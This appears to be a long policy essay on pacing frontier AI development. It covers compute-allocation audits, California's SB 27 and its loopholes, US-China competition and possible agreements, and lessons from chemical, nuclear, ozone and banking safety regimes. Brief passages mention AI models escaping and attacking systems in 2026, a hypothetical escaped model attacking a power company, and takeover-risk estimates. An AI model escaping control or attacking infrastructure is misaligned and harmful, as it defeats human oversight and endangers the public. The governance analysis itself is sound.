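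Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a way for inspectors to check what share of a company's computing power goes to capabilities research. The company would log every job its chips ran, classify each as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. In their example, that share falls from about two-thirds to 20%. They thought their basic method would be too weak for a real slowdown, when labs would have much more reason to cheat, but they expected extra checks to limit the error to about 6%.

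If that error means 6% of all the company's computing power, a lab reporting 20% might be using 26%, which is tolerable. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter rule, which leaves only 5% for capabilities research, the same error could let a lab use more than twice the permitted amount, so a tighter limit needs a more accurate audit.

A waiting period needs these logs too. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a lab can evade nearly any limit on its research by doing the forbidden work on computers nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the totals where a false statement brings real liability, such as in their financial reports. For a listed company like Anthropic, lying there would be much riskier than in a blog post.

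The fourth option, a limit on risk, would reward labs for anything that made them safer, including using a less efficient but more transparent kind of model. The AI Futures Project considers it the best rule if done well, but its example shows that even this rule might allow a lot of danger. If three companies each had a 1% monthly chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project arrived at the figure by asking what the United States could achieve without falling behind China, and it estimated the risk of a full-speed race at 75%. It compares this with American aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

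No assessor can measure such a risk precisely. Amodei's capability thresholds don't require a number for it, but they have a similar problem because someone must decide which safeguards match which capabilities. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers these thresholds to a cap on research computing because they reward safer models as well as slower progress. The thresholds would also suit a company that already spends heavily on safeguards. Lifland prefers the cap.

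*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that the cap works as well as the wait or slightly better, and that the best policy is to use both. The cap slows research at once, while the wait has more effect after AI has taken over most of the research.

### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill that does combine them. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reported that Becker presented it with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of computing power that a "very large frontier developer" could use for frontier research. The developer would also have to wait after each change to a frontier model's weights before using the model in that research. The bill leaves both the cap and the length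 of the wait blank.

A developer is "very large" if it spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The members of the AI Futures Project and others who wrote *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) support the bill, and have advised one of its sponsors, but they listed several ways around it:

- The limits cover only models above 10²⁵ operations. A new model just below that line may already be better than the older, larger models the wait would allow.
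- Only spending on models above the line counts toward the $1 billion, so a company that relies on smaller ones might avoid the cap altogether.
- A start-up could do research with a large lab's newest model without any wait, and the results might find their way back to the lab.
- Each developer chooses how to count its operations, and can pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

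The first of these could defeat the purpose of the bill. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds in a year. A small model trained today with 10²⁵ operations would then match a year-old model trained with 3 × 10²⁵. With a one-year wait, a lab whose year-old model used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would lose nothing by switching to the small model. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

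SB 27's limits would begin on April 1, 2027, but independent checks of the computing reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months later. In the earlier repeated game with a 10% monthly chance of a decisive winner, restraint could last only if the gap was six months or less. The April start is also ambitious, because a California bill takes effect before the following January only if two-thirds of each house agree that it is urgent.

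The proposed penalty is far stronger than the one in SB 53. A court could order a company to stop, and could fine it for each day of each violation, up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The size of the fine could depend heavily on this percentage, which the bill also leaves blank. At $1 million a day, a lab that cheated for 30 days would risk $30 million, much less than the $200 million it gained in the earlier example. If the legislature chose 0.1% of annual revenue, the same lab would risk $1.5 billion.

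A less drastic bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53's safety standards and outside review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB* (for "Read the Bill"), endorsed both AB 1 and SB 27. He wrote that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, for fear that it would be carried out badly or too aggressively, but that the situation had become urgent enough to justify that risk. Lawmakers also introduced SB 11, an outright moratorium.

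### Washington and the states

Congress could override these state laws. In its March *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the document calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The framework also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

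The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft that its sponsors have not formally introduced, would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that the draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals. Three years could be too long, because all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now have median dates in 2027 for an AI that can fully automate AI research. They expect faster progress than most people and may well be wrong, but a law that suspends state rules should at least put a working federal rule in place first.

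Opponents in Congress have so far blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, but Trump would still have to sign it. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further. States could then protect the public if Congress set the floor too low, but one state's mistake could affect the whole country, because a lab can hardly train a separate model for California.

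Florida has tried to restrict OpenAI through a consumer-protection suit rather than an AI law. In September a federal judge returned the suit to a state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary order that would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). By early December the court had apparently not ruled on the request.

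Existing law can be used now, and it has no threshold to argue about. The White House framework would preserve general state laws that protect children and consumers, although Florida's request comes close to regulating AI development, which the framework would forbid. But an order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic, Google and xAI free to continue, so OpenAI would be the lab that waits while its rivals release. Fear of similar suits might make the other labs more careful, or they might take OpenAI's customers.

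### The case against binding rules

A law can lock in a bad idea. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports preparing to slow AI down but warns that there is no agreed definition of pacing, so hurried policymakers may adopt a flawed version. He also thinks a complete halt would be a mistake if development later resumed in worse conditions. SB 27's treatment of small models shows that the worry about flawed rules is reasonable. An expiry date would force lawmakers to review such a rule, though labs might then delay complying and lobby for it to lapse.

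Labs must pay for auditors and paperwork, and a required wait also delays useful work along with dangerous work. A drug that arrives three months later may be too late for some patients. The loss is smaller than it first appears, because a lab may use the computing power it can't use for research to serve customers instead. The loss falls mainly on future products, so it is hard to measure and easy for both sides to exaggerate.

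Tests will also block some safe models. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it will fail 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones on average, so about two-thirds of the blocked releases will be mistakes. The test may still be worthwhile if a dangerous release would be catastrophic. But companies will be able to point to many real cases of pointless delay, while the public will never see the disasters the rule prevented. A second, more careful test for models that fail the first would remove many of the mistakes, but it would take more time.

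The most serious objection is that governments could abuse the power such rules give them. An official who can block a model for being too risky could also block one because its maker has offended the president. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order covered Anthropic's models while its rivals' models stayed on sale. The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on risk but considers it especially open to this abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A cap on research computing applies the same percentage to every lab, so favoritism is easier to spot.

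Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of assessing risk is so immature, but would still rather have the government decide than the companies. A right of appeal would help if the law also specified whether the model could stay on sale during the appeal. Allowing sales would let a lab use the appeal to finish its four profitable weeks, but blocking them would let a hostile official deprive a company of those weeks even if the official lost the case.

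## What happens when foreign or open-weight developers stay outside the rules?

An American law can make Alder and Birch wait the same month, but it has little power over a third lab, Dogwood, in Shanghai. If Dogwood keeps working while they wait, it may finish an equally strong model without the safeguards and let anyone download it. Hospitals would then face the same attacks, the American labs would lose customers, and a rival government might gain a military advantage.

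Dario Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as writing that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over China. If American labs slow down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead while taking risks that American companies avoid. Even without an accident, he thinks those projects could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

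### How far behind the followers are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. That gap may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

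These figures are less precise than they look, because labs release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the follower with the next leading model above or below it in score, or fit a smooth line to each group, and that these methods give different answers.

The gap in months also shrinks when the frontier moves faster. Open-weight models trail by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, that is seven months of progress. But the best score rose from about 153 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or roughly 23 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take about four months. Followers can therefore seem to be catching up when the difference in ability hasn't changed.

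A general score is also a poor guide to a particular danger. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones (Froman and McGuire, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). In a joint US-UK government test of cyberattack ability, however, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that a newer version took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model, though it still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index.

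Alder's hospitals have the length of this lag to repair their systems. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, they can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Distillation and American customers

The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using American models' outputs on an "industrial scale" to train their own. It is unclear how much this distillation helps them. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

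Amodei has proposed a crackdown on distillation, but Shultz calls it a commercial concern and not a security threat. It can be both, because the ability to find software flaws is just as dangerous when it is copied from another model.

Many American companies also use Chinese models. In a November 2026 report covered by The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Companies choose these models because they are good enough, easy to customize and cheap, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes them as drastically cheaper. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

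A rule that makes American models more expensive could therefore send more business to developers it doesn't cover. A short delay has less effect. If American models are four months ahead of the free alternative and a law delays each release by one month, customers can still buy an American model that is three months ahead.

### A lead as a budget

Suppose American labs are seven months ahead of Dogwood and stop all development while Dogwood continues at its usual pace. If the pause lasts longer than seven months, the American labs lose first place. By this calculation, a country can use each month of its lead for safety only once, unless it pulls ahead again.

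If Dogwood learns partly from the leaders, the budget lasts longer, because a paused leader produces nothing new to copy. Suppose Dogwood's own research gives it half a month of normal progress each month, and copying closes one-fourteenth of its gap with the leaders each month. When the gap is seven months, copying adds another half month of progress, so Dogwood keeps pace with the leaders but never catches up.

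Now the American labs pause. In the first month Dogwood gains a full month, which reduces the gap to six months. In the second, copying adds only 6/14 of a month, or 0.43, so Dogwood gains 0.93 months. After seven months it is about 1.3 months behind, and it draws level in the tenth month.

More generally, let L be the lead and a the share of Dogwood's normal pace that comes from its own research. If copying stays proportional to the gap, a full pause uses up the lead in

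L × ln(1/a) / (1 − a) months.

The next table shows how long a seven-month lead would last. In the last row, Dogwood moves 50% faster than the leaders' normal pace, perhaps because AI has begun to speed up its research.

| Dogwood's progress | American labs stop | American labs go at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| All its own | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half copied at first | About 10 months | The lead never quite disappears, but halves about every 10 months |
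| Three-quarters copied at first | About 13 months | The lead settles at just over 2 months |
| All its own, and 50% faster | Less than 5 months | 7 months |

The result depends most on the size of the lead, how much followers copy, and whether they can replace copying with their own research. If Dogwood responds to the pause by doing enough extra research to keep its old pace, the budget falls back to seven months. If it steals the leaders' weights, the lead disappears. If all copying stopped on the first day of the pause, Dogwood would continue at half speed and need 14 months to catch up, unless it found a substitute for copying.

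Proposed slowdowns differ greatly in how much of the American lead over China they would use up. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposes would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A seven-month lead would be long enough to absorb that delay, but a four-month lead might not be. Neither would be long enough for the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger, so a delay that long requires China to slow down too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

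Most safety rules would slow a lab far less than a long pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the American rules proposed at the time would add only 1% to 2% to the cost of development. If 2% more cost meant 2% slower progress, a lab would lose about a week a year and take 29 years to lose a seven-month lead. Strange Loop Canon objects that nobody can separate safety work neatly from other work, because coordinating with evaluators slows the whole organization. If the slowdown were 20%, the lead would last about three years. The objection that China would catch up is therefore strong against a long pause by one country, but weak against audits, incident reports or a month's delay in release while research continues.

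### Chips and export controls

Export controls aim to give the leading labs more time by slowing the followers. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In the half-copying example, controls that cut Dogwood's own research by a fifth would give the American labs about another month and a half.

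Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it (Anthropic). The company benefits from weaker Chinese competitors, so its support for controls proves little about its motives. Its refusal to serve companies majority-owned by firms in China, wherever they operate, is better evidence of sincerity because it gave up customers, although the ban also makes distillation harder.

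Export controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Meanwhile it would use smuggled chips and stolen advances to stay within one or two years of the leading models, and try to win by applying AI more widely. The measured gap in models is already smaller than that. The controls may still have kept it from closing, but nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done with unlimited chips.

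### Rules for whoever sells

A government can also apply its rules to everyone who sells in its market. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. If America did the same, Dogwood would have to meet the same testing requirements as Alder before selling to an American hospital, and Alder would no longer lose that customer for being careful. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

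Market access gives a government little power over a company that gives its model away. Dogwood may have no American revenue to fine and no American office to inspect. The government can still regulate the American cloud companies that run Dogwood's model for paying customers, and it can tell hospitals and banks which models they may use. The House committee chairs proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such rules could protect Alder's sales to large, law-abiding customers, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who runs the model on private computers.

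American developers of open-weight models are easier to regulate than foreign ones. A law could require Meta or Amazon to finish testing before publishing any weights, which makes sense because published weights can't be recalled. But if testing holds back an American model when a similar Chinese one is already available, the law protects the public very little and gives the Chinese model more users. Testing is more useful when the American model would be the first of its kind available to download.

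### Whether the lead would decide anything

Amodei's argument assumes that falling behind would be disastrous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the country that built it might no longer control it.

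*Counter considerations on AI arms races* singles out the premise that AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to achieve complete world domination. If that premise is false, a country that loses the lead for a few months suffers commercially and perhaps militarily, but can recover. If it is true, winning the race is worthwhile only for a country that can control the AI it builds.

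Shultz also disputes Amodei's assumption that American companies are carefully preventing the risks Chinese companies would take. The escapes and attacks by American models in 2026 support Shultz. These incidents don't show that Chinese labs are more careful. The safety index gave DeepSeek a failing grade and found that Z.ai had published no safety framework. But if both sides are careless, an American lead protects the public less than Amodei suggests.

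### Possible agreements with China

In his September essay, Amodei described several levels of agreement, which ABC News summarized from the easiest to the hardest.

| Agreement | What each country would accept | Why it is easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses | No use of AI to make biological weapons, and no models that let users do so | Both governments fear the same attacks and give up little |
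| Testing before release | Checks for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body | Each must trust the other's tests or let outsiders see its models |
| "Speed limit" on self-improving AI | A slower pace for models that develop better versions of themselves | Each must verify research that the other can easily hide |

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. By November he still thought a complete stop or pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei), and he wanted to coordinate with China on safety without relaxing export controls.

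China may not accept an equal slowdown combined with chip controls, because both would help keep the United States ahead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (Salib, 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*) think China will refuse any deal that makes it permanently second. They would use the threat of "throttling" to push China toward a mutual deal. Such a threat can make China more willing to agree, but it can also convince Chinese leaders that the United States cares more about staying ahead than about safety.

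The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would go much further than Amodei's. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. The proposal would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 exceeded the upper limit about fourfold.

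The two countries would be the first members of an executive council. Other governments that joined would gain security and access to computing for permitted uses, and those that refused to join could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the two countries paused, the next-closest developer would catch up with them, probably within a couple of years, so enforcement would have to be global.

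They acknowledge several costs:

- People would lose the benefits of more capable AI.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would suffer losses.
- The agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they expect fewer than on the present course.

Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and doubt that developers will solve alignment in time. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could agree with every step of their design and still reject it because the drawbacks outweigh the risk. The researchers also concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

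Others doubt that any serious limit is achievable. Gordon Goldstein (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*) points out that arms control took decades to build, that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that an agreement would have to cover chip makers as well as labs. He thinks China is interested in safeguards mainly to reduce America's advantage. In June, Ferguson (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. These are good reasons not to expect a limit on the speed of AI development soon, but they apply much less to a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, which neither the US nor China wants terrorists to have.

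### China's own rules

China already regulates AI, and in one respect it has required more than the US government. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-made content. But the 2023 rules focus heavily on political content. They also exempt research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so Dogwood could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to those rules.

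Other Chinese documents discuss the risks that worry Amodei. A national standards committee listed loss of human control as a risk in its voluntary AI safety framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that covered red-teaming. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. This evidence weakens the claim that Chinese officials have no interest in AI safety, though it doesn't prove that China would accept limits on its best labs.

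### The incident hotline

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Presidents Trump and Xi met later that week, and both governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

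Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and a government can't warn anyone about an incident that its labs haven't noticed or reported. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

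The dialogue could eventually lead to more. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, expected no treaty from it but urged both sides to discuss loss of control and to begin talking explicitly about pace. On November 10 Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them, an agenda that resembles the second of Amodei's levels. At that point the two governments were still only planning to set up the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

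## What made safety rules hold or fail in other competitive industries?

Companies in other industries wanted safety rules before AI labs did, even though each company might gain by breaking them. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, refrigerant producers and international banks accepted such rules alongside others in their industries. They have had decades to keep or evade those rules, and researchers have measured some of the results.

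### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, began requiring its members to adopt a program called Responsible Care.

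The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could satisfy the rule by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A decade later the association still hadn't expelled any company for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another.

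In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies belonged to the program. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant with others of its size that made similar products.

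Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterward. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but only the non-members sped up their cuts after 1990. The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

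King and Lenox suggested that some companies joined to hide how much they polluted. A heavy polluter gains the most from a membership that makes it look like everyone else, and nobody was checking. The industry was also protecting its reputation, which a trade association can do by improving public opinion of chemical plants even if their emissions stay the same. The program may have succeeded at that. Barnett and King found that it reduced the harm that a member's troubles did to the rest of the industry.

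From 2005 the program tried to remedy this by making third-party certification mandatory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants, some in the program and some not, and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents either. These results don't rule out a small benefit. But a certifier mainly checks whether a company has the required management system, and a company can have one and still pollute as much as before. Companies also hire their own certifiers, as the plants in Gujarat hired the auditors who falsely passed them.

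The program has defenders. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, this research had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but the two certification studies give that claim little support. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill for the US president, cited an analysis that attributed the program's success to peer pressure among executives. Peer pressure may have improved things that King and Lenox didn't measure, such as emergency planning. In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the American Chemistry Council, the association's successor, advertises large improvements since 2017, including a 39% cut in sulfur-oxide emissions relative to output. Those figures cover only members, so they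 can't show whether membership caused the improvements.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to police itself as well as submit to strict regulation, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it.

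INPO inspects each plant with teams of its own staff and engineers on loan from other utilities. The teams apply standards that often go beyond the law and give the plant a numerical rating, which INPO and the utility keep confidential. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), when a utility ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. It had never needed to do so when the report was written, but a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the industry's mutual insurer can read the inspection reports and that a plant's rating affects what it pays for insurance.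 During its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific problems.

INPO has the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox noted that INPO has twice shown the regulator its assessment of a utility, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, calling the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The regulator also did its own inspections, and in 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that it was relying on INPO's evaluations instead.

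In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. These figures come from INPO itself, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility was a member, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and stricter regulation and growing experience would also have helped. The chemical industry's emissions fell by nearly half in less than a decade, and Responsible Care would have looked like a success if there had been no comparison group.

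The campaign group Nukewatch objects that INPO keeps no public record of the kind a government regulator must keep. Secrecy probably makes plant managers more open with inspectors, but it means nearby residents must rely on the regulator to learn about a problem.

Nuclear operators also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Regulation limited competition between them, so a utility rarely lost customers by helping another. Safety also saved them money, because restarting a reactor after even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

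Camacho reports that this arrangement is now under strain. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Of the nine in a federal pilot program, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. A second, Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join as early as this year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they may still join, and INPO was talking to many others. But as companies that don't yet share the established industry's strong safety culture were entering the field, the regulator was planning to reduce its inspections, partly because of that culture.

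### Refrigerant makers and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while lobbying against any immediate restriction.

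The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, and European governments mostly didn't follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont had found possible substitutes and in 1980 patented a way to make the leading one, according to Dialogue Earth. But the substitutes cost far more than CFCs, so customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were available, and DuPont stopped funding the research.

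The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 made stricter American rules likely. DuPont now had much to gain from an international rule. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. DuPont supported worldwide limits in 1986. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its executives said that only the science had mattered. Maxwell and Briscoe were skeptical, because the company had already been moving toward substitutes for two years.

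In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production by 2000, and in 1990 they changed this to a complete phase-out. The treaty restricted CFC trade with countries that didn't join and threatened a ban on products those countries made with CFCs. Developing countries that joined received money to help them switch away from CFCs.

Rivals fought over the details of the ozone treaty. A diplomat's account published by ADST, which collects oral histories of American diplomacy, says that the Europeans wanted to limit only the production of CFCs. They exported about 40% of what they made, so they could have met a falling limit by cutting exports, with little effect on their own customers. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) says that DuPont and its British rival ICI helped shape their governments' negotiating positions.

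Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the OECD singled out its trade restrictions as novel. It's hard to say how much the restrictions contributed, since the treaty also offered money and the largest producers wanted to sell substitutes.

Scientists can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had started rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

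### Banks and the Basel accord

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners would lose before its depositors lost any. Holding more capital makes a bank safer but, in most bankers' view, less profitable, so a country with lax rules could give its banks an advantage abroad. The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) therefore aimed both to make international banks sounder and to reduce this "competitive inequality". Supervisors from a dozen countries agreed that by the end of 1992 these banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, after adjusting for risk. Each country's own supervisors put the rule into force.

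The accord counted assets at 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100% of their value, depending on their risk category. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so the bank needed $8 million of capital whether the company was thriving or close to failure. Since riskier borrowers pay more interest, a bank could raise its profits by lending to them without holding more capital.

Banks could also reduce the capital they needed by making shorter loans. A 13-month loan of $100 million to a bank outside the group of mostly rich countries that the accord favored required $8 million of capital, but an 11-month loan required only $1.6 million. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review for the Basel Committee, found signs that lending to such banks had shifted toward shorter terms.

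The largest loophole was securitization. A bank moved loans to a separate company, which paid for them by selling securities to investors. The bank often promised to cover the first losses, so it kept most of the risk while its required capital could fall by more than half. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of these securities outstanding, not counting those based on mortgages. That equaled, on average, more than a quarter of each group's risk-weighted loans. Banks also had reasons to securitize other than lowering their required capital.

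Jackson and colleagues concluded that the accord had probably made weak banks hold more capital, at least at first, though they couldn't separate its effect from pressure by investors. The average capital ratio of major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and it rose most where it had been lowest. Lall quotes a harsher assessment, which called the accord "useless for regulators and costly for banks".

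They found no persuasive evidence that the rule had made competition fairer. The spread between countries' average ratios halved by 1992, then returned to its 1988 level by 1996. One study they reviewed found that the accord's announcements had significantly raised bank share prices only in Japan, perhaps because investors thought the accord had calmed foreign anger at Japanese banks' growing market share. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, also doubted that common capital rules had achieved either aim.

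### What the better results have in common

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Montreal Protocol | Basel accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members agreed | Over 100 management practices, with no emissions targets | Standards above the legal minimum, and regular inspections | A timetable for ending CFC production | Capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets |
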